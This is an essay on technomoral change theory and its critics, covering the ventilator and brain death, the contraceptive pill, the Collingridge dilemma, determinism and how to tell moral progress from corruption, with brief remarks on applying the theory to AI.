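# Objections to technomoral change theory and the limits of applying it to AI

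## What technomoral change theory says

Technomoral change is a change in a society's moral beliefs and practices that a technology helps bring about. For example, doctors redefined death after hospitals began using ventilators, and hardly anyone argued about the moral standing of a fertilised egg before doctors could follow human development from conception. The theory of how such changes happen is mainly the work of Dutch philosophers of technology, above all Tsjalling Swierstra of Maastricht University, who developed it from the 2000s on with Dirk Stemerding, Marianne Boenink and others. They drew on the American pragmatist John Dewey, who held that norms and values begin as solutions to practical problems and change when those problems change. They also wanted to help people judge a technology before it spreads, which is difficult because people judge it by their current moral standards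 and the technology may change those standards.

### Hard and soft impacts

In *Identifying the Normative Challenges Posed by Technology's 'Soft' Impacts*, Swierstra (2015) calls an effect of a technology a hard impact if experts can quantify it, nobody seriously disputes that it is a harm, and the technology directly causes it. Examples include the damage from a reactor explosion or from a medicine that poisons the people who take it. Regulators know roughly how to respond to hard impacts because they can measure the damage and look for the company to hold accountable.

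Soft impacts are changes in norms, relations and meanings, and they fail at least one of the tests. The oldest example Swierstra gives comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates complains that writing will ruin people's memories and give the masses access to knowledge fit only for their natural rulers. A modern example is the worry that Facebook has made friendship shallower. No one can quantify that effect, people disagree about whether the new kind of friendship is worse or merely different, and users help cause the change through how they use the site. Policymakers and engineers therefore tend to leave such effects to private choice, and nobody is held responsible for them.

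The border between the two is gradual. A biologist may be able to calculate the chance that a genetically modified plant will spread in the wild, while the public disagrees about whether the spread would matter. The border also shifts over time. Calling a food product "unnatural" was once a serious criticism, while calling it "unsustainable" hardly counted as one. Engineers and policymakers now take the second criticism seriously and give little weight to the first. Swierstra uses the distinction as shorthand but does not endorse it. He considers it largely rhetorical, a way for powerful parties to mark off the effects they are willing to take responsibility for.

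Effects on morality are the most difficult soft impacts to assess because a technology may change the standard by which people judge it, whereas the standard for a hard impact stays fixed while people measure the effect. The contraceptive pill, for example, helped to weaken the norm of chastity by which its early critics condemned it.

### From routine to controversy and back

The theory describes this shift as a cycle, which Swierstra (2013) sets out most fully in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*. The cycle begins with a moral routine, a norm or value that people follow without thinking until something disturbs it. Swierstra borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. The thought of killing an obnoxious colleague never occurs to a decent person, and it would be alarming if someone had to deliberate about it. In *Exploring Techno-Moral Change*, Swierstra, Stemerding and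 Boenink (2009) reserve the word "morality" for silent routines like this one, which they call "cold". They use "ethics" for the open reflection and argument that start when a routine fails, which they call "hot".

A technology can disturb a routine by changing what people know or notice. Researchers used X-rays and computer-aided statistics to link smoking to cancer, and offering cigarettes to guests, once a courtesy, would now shock them. A technology can also change what people are able to do. Philosophers have long held that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Swierstra adds that "can" sometimes implies "ought". Someone who cannot swim has no duty to jump in after a drowning stranger, but if a boat becomes available, a duty to help may arise. Embryo testing works in the same way. Parents of a severely disabled child once saw the disability as fate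 or the will of God. Now that a test exists, declining it is a choice, and other people may ask the parents to justify it.

In the argument that follows, promoters of a technology usually promise that it will serve values people already hold, and opponents warn that it threatens those same values, so both sides judge it by current morality. People can restore the fit between technology and morality by changing one or both. At the end of the cycle, they may return to the old norm (perhaps with a better understanding of it), settle into a new routine, or leave the matter unresolved. Swierstra holds that technology provokes moral change but does not cause it, because human beings devise the answers.

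Swierstra pictures morality as a force field in which many norms and values pull at once, so a single norm does not usually give way to its opposite. People mostly agree on what matters but differ over what matters most. A father who cares about both his daughter's happiness and his family's standing learns which matters more to him only when he has to choose. A technology can strengthen or weaken the pull of a norm or value, and change how many people feel it.

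### The ventilator and the definition of death

Writers on technomoral change often discuss the mechanical ventilator. Hillenbrink and Löhr (2026), in *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?*, still list it with autonomous weapons and gene editing as an invention that creates situations existing concepts cannot fully explain. *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, by Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), gives the most detailed account of its history in this literature.

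Before the 1950s, doctors could treat "alive" and "dead" as plain descriptions and seldom needed a theory of the difference. The ventilator, which came into use early in that decade, keeps a patient's heart going by pumping air into the lungs. Electroencephalography (EEG), which dates from the 1930s and records the brain's electrical activity, showed that some of these patients had no brain activity at all. Transplant surgery made the distinction between life and death more important. Surgeons performed the first successful kidney transplant in 1954 and the first heart transplant in 1967. A kidney donor can live on with the other kidney, but surgeons held to the rule that donors of other vital organs must be dead. Yet a transplant could succeed only if the donor's bodily functions had not completely stopped, so the donor had to be, in Swierstra's words, "dead enough, but not yet completely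 dead".

The doctors on the wards were the first to be unsure how to think about comatose patients. The neurologist C. Miller Fisher said of those he saw in 1955 that "we had no language to describe them". In 1957 anaesthesiologists took the problem to Pope Pius XII, who answered that defining death was a job for doctors. Two American newspapers then drew opposite conclusions from his statement, one that doctors might do everything possible to keep such a patient alive, the other that they might withdraw artificial means. At a Ciba Foundation symposium in 1966, the participants could not agree on whether to redefine death, and some warned against doing so merely to help transplantation.

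A committee of the Harvard Medical School brought these inquiries together in 1968. Its members disagreed about whether they were defining irreversible coma, the death of the brain, or death itself. Henry Beecher, the chairman, was mainly concerned with how to treat patients at the bedside, while the neurologist Robert Schwab had been interested in the physiological signs of death since the 1940s. Some members also wanted criteria that would not hold back transplant surgery, though the committee avoided suggesting that this was its motive. Doctors soon accepted the criteria fairly widely, and "brain death" entered medical practice. Critics have attacked the criteria ever since as philosophically shallow and too convenient for surgeons.

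The old rule against taking vital organs from the living stayed the same, but the concept of death changed, so surgeons could now take organs from patients whom an earlier generation of doctors would have counted as alive. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) argues more generally that concepts such as "brain death" shape a technology's moral effects, and that the same technology might have had different effects if people had understood it through other concepts.

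Ciclosporin soon disturbed the new routine. The drug suppresses the immune system's attack on a foreign organ, and it turned transplantation from an experiment into a standard treatment. More patients claimed an organ as their right, and donors became scarce. The Dutch have argued about the shortage since the 1970s. They have discussed technological remedies, such as artificial organs or organs from animals, and moral ones, such as presuming consent unless a person objects, or giving organs only to people willing to donate their own.

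Nickel and colleagues think the language of routines leaves out much of this history. People spent ten to fifteen years unsure which concepts and values applied, rather than exchanging one routine for another, and different people were unsure about different things. On their account, moral uncertainty, which people feel as distress, leads them to search together for a way to resolve it. They also note that a routine can change without a dispute, and that a technology can unsettle people before anyone has used it. They offer this as an amendment to the theory and keep the idea that technology disrupts moral routines.

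### Six mechanisms

The cycle describes the course of a change but is less specific about how a device gets a grip on morality in the first place. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, sorted the existing case studies into six mechanisms, without claiming that the list is complete:

- Options: a technology opens courses of action that nobody had before, as the ventilator did, and sometimes closes others.
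- Costs: it makes an act easier or harder, as anonymity lets people insult strangers online at little risk.
- New relationships: it puts people in touch with distant others, and perhaps with robots, and they must work out what they owe them.
- Burdens and expectations: it changes what people expect of each other, as email led many employers to expect prompt replies.
- Balance of power: it strengthens one party against another, as online price comparison did for American car buyers.
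- Perception: it supplies new information, images and metaphors, as ultrasound let parents see a foetus as a possible patient.

One device can work through several of these at once. A smartphone gives its owner the option of filming a concert instead of listening to it, makes it easier to stay in touch, creates pressure to answer quickly, and lets a bystander record police violence. Researchers often disagree about the direction of the effect, even in hindsight. Some economists credit washing machines and other household appliances with freeing women for paid work, which people then came to expect of them. Other researchers reply that families began to expect cleaner clothes, and that women did as much housework as before. Danaher and Sætra decline to choose between these accounts, because in both the machine changed what members of a household expected from one another.

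Danaher and Sætra distinguish social morality from ideal morality. Social morality is what people in a society believe to be good and right, and how they act on it, while ideal morality is what is in fact good and right, whatever people believe. They confine their six mechanisms to social morality and leave open whether ideal morality ever changes. Swierstra and colleagues similarly separate describing a possible moral change from evaluating it. Swierstra thinks most ethicists have ignored moral change because they fear that admitting it would make them relativists, but he does not think it would.

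### Scenarios and design

The theory's main practical use is in technology assessment, which means judging a technology's effects in advance. For hard impacts, analysts multiply the chance of an accident by the size of the harm. This calculation does not work for soft impacts, which are gradual changes in practices such as nursing or raising children and depend on how people respond. Swierstra concludes that analysts have to anticipate soft impacts through stories. A technomoral scenario is a plausible story about how a new technology might set off a moral controversy and how the controversy might end.

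The 2009 study by Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink demonstrates the method on an "ObesityPill", an imaginary drug that would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. The story has four stages, starting with the status quo in the Netherlands, where people talk about obesity in two competing ways. Some blame the individual's weak will, while others blame an unhealthy environment and ask the state to change it. Next the pill arrives, and its makers promise to cure the obese, save public money and free humanity from the whims of the body.

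For the third stage, the conflict, the scenario writers use arguments about consequences, rights, justice and the good life that recur in disputes over new technology. People who believe in willpower object that users of the pill are buying what others had to work for. People who believe in a healthier environment fear that the rich will protect themselves with the pill and that governments will lose interest in the conditions that make poorer people ill.

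The ending is the hardest part to imagine, and Swierstra and colleagues offer two guidelines for making it plausible. Broad principles, such as respect for autonomy and the avoidance of harm, change slowly, while their application to particular cases changes fast. And a norm gains support when technology makes it easier to live by. In their ending, doctors first prescribe the pill only to the seriously ill. Then the boundary between a disease and a bad habit blurs, healthy people order the drug over the internet, and people stop seeing obesity as a sin. They call this outcome "the liberation of fun" and present it as one of several plausible endings. Swierstra and Keulartz (2011) later asked how genomics might change the way people argue about morals and politics.

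Proponents of these scenarios do not claim to predict the future. They hope the scenarios will leave policymakers less surprised by public reactions, as many were when Europeans turned against Monsanto's genetically modified crops. They also hope to compare the old and new moralities before a technology is in general use, which is easier than doing so afterwards, when the new morality seems self-evident. Scenarios therefore bear on the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology's effects become visible only when it is already hard to change. Swierstra and colleagues do not use either morality as the standard for judging the other, because people today may see something that their descendants will overlook, and their descendants may have learned something.

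Engineers have applied the theory's central idea to design. If values can change while a product is in use, a design that fits today's values may fit badly in ten years. *Design for value change* (Van de Poel, 2018) classifies the ways values change during a technology's adoption and use, and discusses the implications for designers. Its themes include adaptability, flexibility and robustness. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* gives the example of social media, where, as fake news and political polarisation grew, truth and the prevention of harm emerged as new values in decisions about which messages to allow.

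Critics object that the theory assumes technology drives history, treats a change in moral opinion as a change in what is right, and offers no way to distinguish moral progress from moral corruption. They also object that AI may develop too fast, and be too much of an agent in its own right, to fit a theory based on technologies such as the contraceptive pill and the ventilator.

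## Technological determinism and the difficulty of steering technology

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely outside social control and shapes society and its values. Scholars mostly use the term as an accusation, and technomoral change theory is open to it. Swierstra, for example, calls the contraceptive pill "a motor of moral change". Critics infer that the theory treats both moral history and people's reasons as effects of technology.

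Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, follows the political scientist Allan Dafoe in splitting technological determinism into two claims. The autonomy claim is that technology develops somewhat independently of control by social forces. The determinacy claim is that technology shapes society, including its values. A person can accept either claim and reject the other. For instance, a government might freely choose which machines to allow, and those machines might still change its citizens' morals.

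Some enthusiasts have accepted both. The motto of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair was "Science Finds – Industry Applies – Man Conforms". Swierstra describes them as reasoning that vaccination, trains and in vitro fertilisation all shocked people at first and then became routine, so values will adapt to whatever comes next. He objects that this argument allows for moral change only by denying that morality has any influence on it. He clearly does not want to be a determinist, but his theory might still commit him to determinism.

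### What the pill did in the Netherlands

Before the pill, the dominant Dutch morality allowed sex only between spouses, and the law did not recognise rape within marriage. In the decades afterwards, sex before marriage became acceptable and marital rape became a crime. Swierstra attributes part of this change to the pill removing the fear of pregnancy, which had backed up the norm of chastity. He also warns against overstating the pill's influence, because forty years later many Dutch people still lived by the morals of the 1950s, and others had chosen sexual freedom long before the pill arrived.

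In *Understanding value change*, van de Poel (2022) re-examines the Dutch case and argues that this explanation rests on an assumption. If the pill worked by making it easier to ignore the old norms, many people must already have wanted to ignore them. In support, van de Poel cites a 2000 article by the Dutch researcher Evert Ketting, who argued that personal values were already shifting around 1963, when the pill reached the Netherlands, although the dominant social norm had not yet changed. Such a gap can last a long time, because people will follow a norm they privately dislike if each believes that everyone else supports it. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls this pluralistic ignorance. Her example is female genital cutting, which is widespread in countries such as Sudan and Burkina Faso although surveys there find low support for it.

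Condoms had existed since the Middle Ages without setting off a sexual revolution, so van de Poel concludes that the pill must have done more than make casual sex safer. One difference was its reliability. Dutch general practitioners had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives because the existing ones often failed and they did not want to share responsibility for the resulting abortions. As Swierstra had also noted, a reliable pill gave doctors who wanted fewer abortions a reason to prescribe it. The pill also had no direct connection with the act of sex, and women could take it for medical reasons, which made it less of a taboo. By 1976, 40% of Dutch women were using it, and van de Poel thinks it unlikely that all of them wanted a looser sexual morality.

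However, the abortion rate hardly changed. According to Ketting, the pill led people to see pregnancy as something to plan, so they became less willing to accept an accidental one, which cancelled out the gain in reliability. His account supports the theory in one respect, since the pill did change a value. But the change was contrary to what the doctors had hoped for, and nobody could have predicted it from the pill itself.

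In the United States, morality also influenced technology. According to *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022), the campaigner Margaret Sanger founded the American Birth Control League in 1921, and in the 1950s her organisation and the philanthropist Katherine McCormick helped fund the research that produced the pill. Historians also describe an earlier sexual revolution among young Americans in the 1920s. Opinion kept changing long after the pill had become ordinary, with the share of Americans who judged premarital sex "not wrong at all" rising from 29% in the early 1970s to 55% by the 2010s. Hopster and colleagues therefore call contraceptives an enabling technology. The sexual revolution would have been difficult without them, but they did not cause it alone.

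Van de Poel concludes that no single cause, whether technology or class struggle, determines value change in every case. Technologies cannot act, but they change the situations in which people act. People respond in ways that make sense to them, and their responses add up to a social change that perhaps none of them intended.

### Nickel's two targets

Popular accounts of the pill usually follow what Nickel calls the Simple Change Model, in which a technology arrives and the vast majority of people replace their old values with new ones. Nickel finds the same assumption in the 2009 study by Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink, where a controversy ends once society has established new routines. This criticism is slightly unfair to Swierstra, whose later article lists the people whose values the pill did not change. But that article sorts people by how much their values changed, while Nickel's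 point is that different groups' values may change in different directions.

Nickel's main example is the pill's reception in the United States, where many evangelicals and African Americans did not move from chastity to sexual freedom. Black Americans had only recently, and tenuously, regained control of their own reproduction after slavery. For them, the pill was one of several birth-limiting technologies, including forced sterilisation, that helped to stigmatise Black fertility. Their values also shifted, but from a different starting point to a different end, though Nickel admits that both are hard to label precisely. Keeping the determinacy claim now requires including each group's history and existing values in it, which Nickel says "waters down the determinacy".

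He also describes changes in which no one gives up a value. A teenager in Sacramento in the 1990s goes online and comes to value open access and playful anonymity. The teenager had no earlier values for that setting, so the new ones replace nothing. No routine fails, and any conflict between online values and everyone else's comes later. Such cases fit poorly with a theory in which moral change begins with a disturbed routine.

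Nickel also objects to the Bypass Model, which explains a society's values by external forces such as technology or political power, with no role for individual experience. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants has argued for a similar view, drawing on his own life. He grew up in Britain in the 1960s and 1970s, absorbed racist and homophobic attitudes, and cannot remember a moment when he lost them. He reasons that if people so rarely notice their values changing, the experience of noticing cannot explain the change, and social structure must be the main explanation.

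Nickel replies that an adjustment can matter even if it is too ordinary to remember. Between 2009 and 2015 the anthropologist Susan MacDougall listened to women in Jordan working out new norms of courtship and marriage in everyday talk about housekeeping and children. Nickel adds that moral change often stalls or ends arbitrarily. Social media has helped to polarise its users, and people remain unsure what to do about it. Some have left the platforms, others stay with misgivings, and Nickel expects governments to differ in their responses too. Such mixed results are hard to explain with a model that includes only external forces.

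The argument from stalemate is the stronger of the two, because MacDougall's observations show that perplexity accompanies change but do not establish that perplexity steers change. A defender of Pleasants could still reply that countries differ in their institutions as well as their citizens' experiences, and that the institutions might explain the different outcomes. Nickel accepts that only empirical work can settle how far explanations need to refer to individuals.

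### Whether the surviving claim is too weak

Swierstra answers the charge of determinism by arguing that technology and society co-evolve, each constantly influencing the other. The car changed landscapes, town planning and youth culture. In the other direction, engineers have built safety, health and sustainability into their products, often after long political struggles. Hopster and colleagues likewise write that technology never determines moral change on its own, and may only trigger a change or push one past a tipping point. Danaher and Sætra also deny that technology is decisive, and their six mechanisms describe ways it can contribute.

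These replies answer the strong form of the charge, but they leave only the claim that technology sometimes contributes to moral change in a direction that depends on circumstances. Few historians would dispute that claim, and hardly any evidence could count against it. In some of the theory's own examples, one technology could have opposing effects. Some brides in the Middle East use a capsule of artificial blood to simulate virginity. The capsule lets women escape the virginity norm, but it may also prolong the norm by sparing everyone an open confrontation, and Swierstra leaves open which effect is stronger. He also notes that the pill, which gave women control over their fertility, could take away one of their grounds for refusing sex in a patriarchal marriage.

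Scholars can also disagree about how a technology contributed to a change. Hopster and colleagues suggest that pistols helped to end duelling in Britain. Sword fighting took years of training that mainly aristocrats received, whereas a merchant could learn to fire a pistol. In their account, the duel lost its value as a mark of gentlemanly honour as the middle classes took it up. Nobody in the eighteenth century could have deduced this from the design of a pistol. The account relies partly on research by the historian Robert Shoemaker, but he rejects the idea that the spread of duelling to the middle classes caused its decline, because the great majority of the London duellists he studied were still gentlemen.

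The theory can still make conditional predictions that evidence could refute. Swierstra predicts, for example, that the more researchers learn about how a pregnant woman's behaviour affects the foetus, the more moral obligations other people will place on her. Van de Poel defends this more modest ambition, arguing that researchers can look for mechanisms that recur across cases as long as they do not assume that any particular one is at work in the next case.

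On this reading, the theory can indicate where a technology will put pressure on morality but not how people will respond. This avoids determinism but gives up much of the theory's power to forecast. Its proponents have yet to measure how often it is right even about the pressure. Hopster and colleagues deliberately chose histories in which technology seemed to play a noteworthy part, so their cases cannot show how often a new technology has no effect on morality.

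### Competition as a source of determinism

Dafoe, from whom Nickel took the two claims, thinks scholars have dismissed determinism too quickly. In a 2015 article, he argued that its truth depends partly on the scale of analysis. Historians who study a single device find people quarrelling over it and changing its design, but over centuries and across many societies, economic and military competition narrows the options. Dafoe calls this theory military-economic adaptationism. A state that refuses a technology that makes its rivals richer or stronger risks decline or conquest, so the societies that last tend to be those that adopted or copied it. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns could let its firearms fall behind during two centuries of relative isolation, but it rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853.

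The argument bears on morality because a society under this kind of pressure also has a reason to drop values that stand in the way of the technology. Co-evolution is then only a partial reply, since Dafoe can grant that people shape technology locally and in the short run. But his mechanism applies only where a technology gives a large advantage and rivals are close enough to exploit it. It therefore explains more about weapons and factories than about sexual morality, where rich countries still disagree about abortion after having the pill for decades.

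Competition also supports the autonomy claim, because rival states may each build a weapon that all of them would prefer did not exist.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology policy, explained why technology escapes control even without rivalry. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he started from the premise that controlling a technology requires knowing what harm it will do and being able to change it. While a technology is new, people can change it easily because its design isn't settled and few depend on it, but they know too little about its effects to justify interfering. By the time the harm is plain, companies have invested in the technology, and other technologies and habits have adjusted to it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was a British royal commission of the early twentieth century,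 which thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. When smog and congestion became the obvious problems, people had already built towns around the car.

The Collingridge dilemma is weaker than the autonomy claim because it does not require technology to follow a course of its own. In the dilemma, steering is difficult because of ignorance and cost, which vary from one technology to another. But co-evolution does not remove the dilemma. Many groups may influence a technology without any of them being able to steer it, and the result may be one that none of them chose.

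The early stage may also offer less control than Collingridge supposed. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, treats the dilemma as a tension between the social conditions for knowledge and those for control. It explains that control requires technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. Legislators seldom provide legal authority or political support before anyone has been harmed.

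Collingridge still thought some control was possible. Since he expected forecasts to fail, he advised people to make decisions they could later correct. This meant watching for signs of error, preferring options where mistakes would be cheap and quick to fix, and keeping alternatives available. By this standard, a country does better with many small power stations that are quick to build than with a few very large ones that take a decade, because it can stop the programme halfway without losing most of its investment.

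Later writers have paid this advice less attention than the dilemma. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, reassessed his work and its use in the literature on responsible innovation, a movement that tries to bring public values into research and development early. They found that writers in this field often cite the dilemma but engage little with the arguments around it. Genus and Stirling think these arguments matter for how societies govern innovation. Read alone, the dilemma seems almost to prove that nobody can steer technology, but Collingridge used it to introduce a book about how to do so.

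### Changing values and Google Glass

Both horns of the dilemma assume that people will recognise a harm when they see it. Technomoral change makes this doubtful, as the weakening of the norm of chastity showed, and adds a third difficulty. *Ethics from Within* (Kudina and Verbeek, 2019) restates the problem: early on, nobody knows how a technology will affect the values people will use to judge it, and once those effects are clear, the technology is hard to redirect.

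The third difficulty also weakens Collingridge's remedy. People can correct a mistake only if they still regard it as one, and a technology that changes their values may remove their reasons for objecting. A fast-spreading technology such as AI leaves them less time to notice.

Kudina and Verbeek reject technomoral scenarios as too speculative to be reliable. They also reject treating the introduction of a technology as a social experiment and regulating it as people learn from it, because this approach gives up on anticipating the effects. They propose instead to study the interaction between a technology and a value as it happens. They start from the theory of technological mediation, according to which devices help to shape how people perceive the world and act in it.

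They tested the proposal on Google Glass, glasses with a small screen and a camera, which Google began selling to selected testers in 2013. A bystander could not easily tell whether the wearer was recording. Kudina and Verbeek examined online discussions of the device to see what people meant by privacy. They found people articulating new meanings of privacy in response to Glass, rather than judging it by a fixed definition. They call this "morality in the making" and argue that observing it allows a modest, evidence-based form of anticipation.

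The study improves on scenarios by recording what real people said about a real product. But people who discuss a gadget online are self-selected, and few members of the public had ever worn Glass. The method also needs a device, or at least a convincing demonstration of one, so it cannot begin as early as a scenario. By then a company may already have fixed much of the design. Glass was also an easy case, because Google stopped selling it to consumers in 2015, before anyone had come to depend on it. Nobody therefore learned whether the new meanings of privacy would have become routine.

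Van de Poel sees no need to choose between these approaches. He recommends anticipating value change as far as possible, monitoring what a technology does once people use it, and keeping its design adjustable. This in effect extends Collingridge's advice from unforeseen harms to unforeseen values. Someone must still decide when to adjust the design. Regulators can track how people's idea of privacy is changing without knowing whether to defend the old idea or accept the new one.

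## Telling moral progress from moral corruption

The claim that technology changes morality is ambiguous. It may mean that people's moral beliefs change, which historians can check, or that what is right changes, which they cannot. Critics accuse technomoral change theorists of showing that beliefs have changed and then writing as if what is right had changed too. If the pill changed sexual morality, and morality determines how people ought to act, then premarital sex was apparently wrong in 1955 and acceptable in 1975 because the pill had gone on sale, which hardly anyone on either side of the argument about premarital sex believes.

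### Changed opinions and changed duties

Danaher and Sætra avoid this mistake by limiting their six mechanisms to social morality. A change in what people believe implies nothing about ideal morality, just as the decline of belief in witches did not by itself show that witches did not exist.

Van de Poel adds that explaining a value change and judging it are largely independent tasks. Two people can agree on exactly how the pill loosened Dutch sexual norms and still disagree about whether the result was good. The explanation doesn't settle the judgement, but it has some bearing on it, because it shows why people changed their minds, and their reasons may look good or bad on reflection.

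Van de Poel allows four verdicts on a value change. It is progress if it brings people's values closer to the right moral values, and regress if it takes them further away. It may also be morally neutral, or uncertain if nobody knows enough about the right values to judge it. The verdict on new technologies is often uncertain, because judging some of their effects takes experience that no one has had yet.

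All four verdicts make sense only if a society can be wrong about what is valuable, and philosophers disagree about how that is possible. If values are simply what people desire, they change easily, but it is hard to see how a whole society could desire the wrong things. Some philosophers therefore count only the desires people endorse on reflection, which excludes a smoker's desire for cigarettes if the smoker wishes not to have it. The philosopher Graham Oddie has examined a version in which people who care about one another adjust their desires until everyone wants the same thing. The problem is that if one member is an egoist, the others may end up wanting whatever the egoist wants. Realists hold that values exist independently of anyone's mind. This makes moral error easy to understand, but it makes it harder to explain how people learn what is valuable, or how values could change.

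Van de Poel suggests treating values as beliefs about what is good. A value change is then a change of belief, which new information or experience can justify even if what is really good has not changed. On this view, engineers can design a device according to the best moral knowledge of their time, and later generations can still be justified in rejecting it.

He doubts that the pill changed what is right, since he sees no new factor that would justify a different sexual morality. That seems too quick, because a reliable contraceptive makes casual sex less likely to lead to an unplanned child, which weakens any objection based on that risk. The principle against carelessly harming others has not changed, but fewer acts now violate it. Likewise, in Swierstra's example of the drowning stranger, the boat creates a duty without making the stranger's life more valuable. Technology can therefore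 change people's duties by changing their circumstances, and a defender of the theory can accept this without becoming a relativist. This argument does not settle the dispute with someone who values chastity for its own sake.

### Progress and regression

Even when explanation is separated from judgement, someone still has to judge whether a moral change is progress or corruption, and the theory gives little help with this. Swierstra (2015) notes that what an earlier generation called "moral decay" now looks like sexual emancipation and the liberation of women. The theory's cycle from old routine to new routine does not show which of these verdicts is correct.

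Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer a fuller standard in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They start with changes that most of their readers will accept as improvements, such as the decline of slavery, the recognition of women's equal rights and the abolition of the cruellest punishments. They sort these changes into ten types, including better compliance with sound norms, more consistent reasoning about whom those norms protect, and better concepts. The concept of sexual harassment, for example, helped victims explain what was wrong with the way others had treated them. They do not think that all the types reduce to one, and they are wary of any fixed account of moral progress because people have so often been wrong about morality.

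Buchanan and Powell also distinguish moral progress from other morally desirable changes. They reserve "moral progress in the robust sense" for changes in which people exercise or improve their moral capacities, such as moral reasoning and sympathy. A speed camera that makes drivers slow down for fear of a fine brings an improvement, but it would bring robust progress only if drivers also came to see speeding as reckless. The murder rate in Europe has fallen about fiftyfold since the fifteenth century. Some scholars attribute the early part of this fall to stronger states, which punished killers, and to the growth of trade, which rewarded people for dealing peacefully with strangers. If they are right, people at first behaved better without becoming morally better. The Blog of the APA's *Vindicating moral progress* (2021) draws a similar line between "narrow" progress, which involves people's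 moral attitudes, and "wide" progress, which need not.

Most of the book concerns gains in inclusion, meaning the extension of moral concern to outsiders. In the chapter "Naturalizing Moral Regression", Buchanan and Powell explain how societies lose these gains. They call inclusive morality a "luxury good" because it spreads and lasts only where people are fairly safe from violence, scarcity and disease. For most of human evolution, trusting a dangerous stranger could be fatal, while shunning a harmless one meant only a missed opportunity. They argue that people therefore inherited a tendency to exclude outsiders when they detect a threat. A politician can trigger this tendency by persuading enough people that outsiders are dangerous, even if they are not, and the outsiders may respond with a hostility that seems to confirm the claim.

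A teaching that widens moral concern can also be used to narrow it. A manual for teachers in Nazi Germany told them to instil the Golden Rule in their pupils, but to make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades". Communication technology determines how far and how fast such beliefs can spread. Buchanan and Powell mention examples from the printing press to Twitter.

Buchanan and Powell's term "regression" covers only part of what critics of technomoral change fear. A society that turns against foreigners has lost something it once had, and many of its members will notice. Moral corruption also includes changes for the worse that people may no longer recognise as such after undergoing them.

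In a review of the book, Allan Gibbard finds the thesis about threats highly plausible but thinks "luxury good" is a strange name for it, since the phrase suggests something people could do without, like an expensive car. He has more serious doubts about open-ended normativity, the ability to examine and change one's norms, which Buchanan and Powell give an important role in moral progress. Gibbard replies that people can revise their norms in many ways, some of which would make things worse, and asks what leads them in one direction or the other. Without an answer, the fact that people thought hard about a new norm does not show that it is better than the old one.

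Brownstein and Kelly (2019), reviewing *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, object that it leaves out attachments to family, friends and neighbours. These attachments are partial by nature, so they do not make moral concern more inclusive, but few people could live well without them. Brownstein and Kelly cite an analysis of about 1.5 million Gallup World Poll responses, in which strong social relationships were almost necessary for being very happy. They think the economic forces that helped widen moral concern have also disrupted communities, so that global progress can accompany local regression.

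This objection matters especially for technomoral change, because many of Swierstra's soft impacts concern friendship, nursing and bringing up children. A measure of inclusion would detect if a social network helped people sympathise with distant strangers, but not if it made their friendships shallower. Buchanan and Powell accept that more inclusion is not always better, and they list the question of when it is worse as an unsolved problem. They also concede that there may be no way to tell whether a gain in one area outweighs a loss in another.

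### De-moralization

The pill best fits the kind of progress called de-moralization, in which people stop treating as a moral matter something that never deserved moral condemnation. Buchanan and Powell give lending money at interest, interracial marriage, homosexual behaviour and premarital sex as examples. They call a norm that wrongly condemns such things a surplus moral constraint. Such a norm can restrict people through their consciences long after the state has stopped punishing them. For example, a gay man who still believes that homosexuality is sinful may deny himself a partner even where the law would let him marry.

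Conservatives argue that if a norm has lasted for centuries, it probably does some good that nobody has noticed. Buchanan and Powell reply that harmful norms can also last for centuries. Some serve a powerful minority, and others survive because anyone who broke them first would suffer for it. A man who thought duelling was absurd might still fight, because refusing would disgrace him. Conservatives also compare society to a house of cards, which falls if anyone removes a card. But a society that fragile could never have adapted to new conditions, so its norms would be unlikely to contain the accumulated wisdom that conservatives see in them.

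They do take the risk of mistakes seriously. For example, a norm that stigmatises unmarried mothers is cruel to the women who break it, but in a society that gives single mothers no support, it might leave women as a whole better off in the long run. They therefore recommend contained experiments, in which people relax a norm in one place or for a limited purpose and watch what happens. They also think judgements are more reliable in hindsight. In the 1970s, for instance, critics of in vitro fertilisation predicted dire social and psychological effects, but these did not occur.

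But people must still decide whether the results they observe are good. Buchanan and Powell openly assume "a broadly liberal moral perspective" in making that decision. Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, shares their liberalism but sees why readers who do not might be dissatisfied. If the standard already includes the claim that premarital sex is harmless, it settles the verdict on the pill, and a conservative has no reason to accept that verdict.

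### Judging a change by the values it produced

Both liberals and conservatives face the further difficulty that people who have lived through a moral change judge it by standards it helped to form. They will tend to approve of the change whether it was good or bad, so their approval is weak evidence that things have improved. Earlier standards are no better as a guide, because people were likely to condemn the change by the standards they held before it.

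Swierstra warns against both moral presentism, a bias towards today's morality, and moral futurism, a bias towards tomorrow's. He also rejects the obvious solution of looking for principles so basic that they never change, because he thinks it would make people less curious and less willing to learn.

Instead, Swierstra follows the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who thought people could question their own prejudices by seeking out conflicting points of view. Technomoral scenarios provide these by setting an imagined morality against the present one. Swierstra compares living with technology to bringing up an adolescent, where parents keep renegotiating the rules and seldom face a single decision to allow or forbid. This is sensible advice for a society with time to keep talking, but it is less useful to a regulator who has to approve or ban a product this year, since it gives no way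 to tell which side has the better argument once everyone has listened. *The normative significance of future moral revolutions* (2022) identifies eight answers to the question of what future moral change should mean for people's values today, but does not defend any of them.

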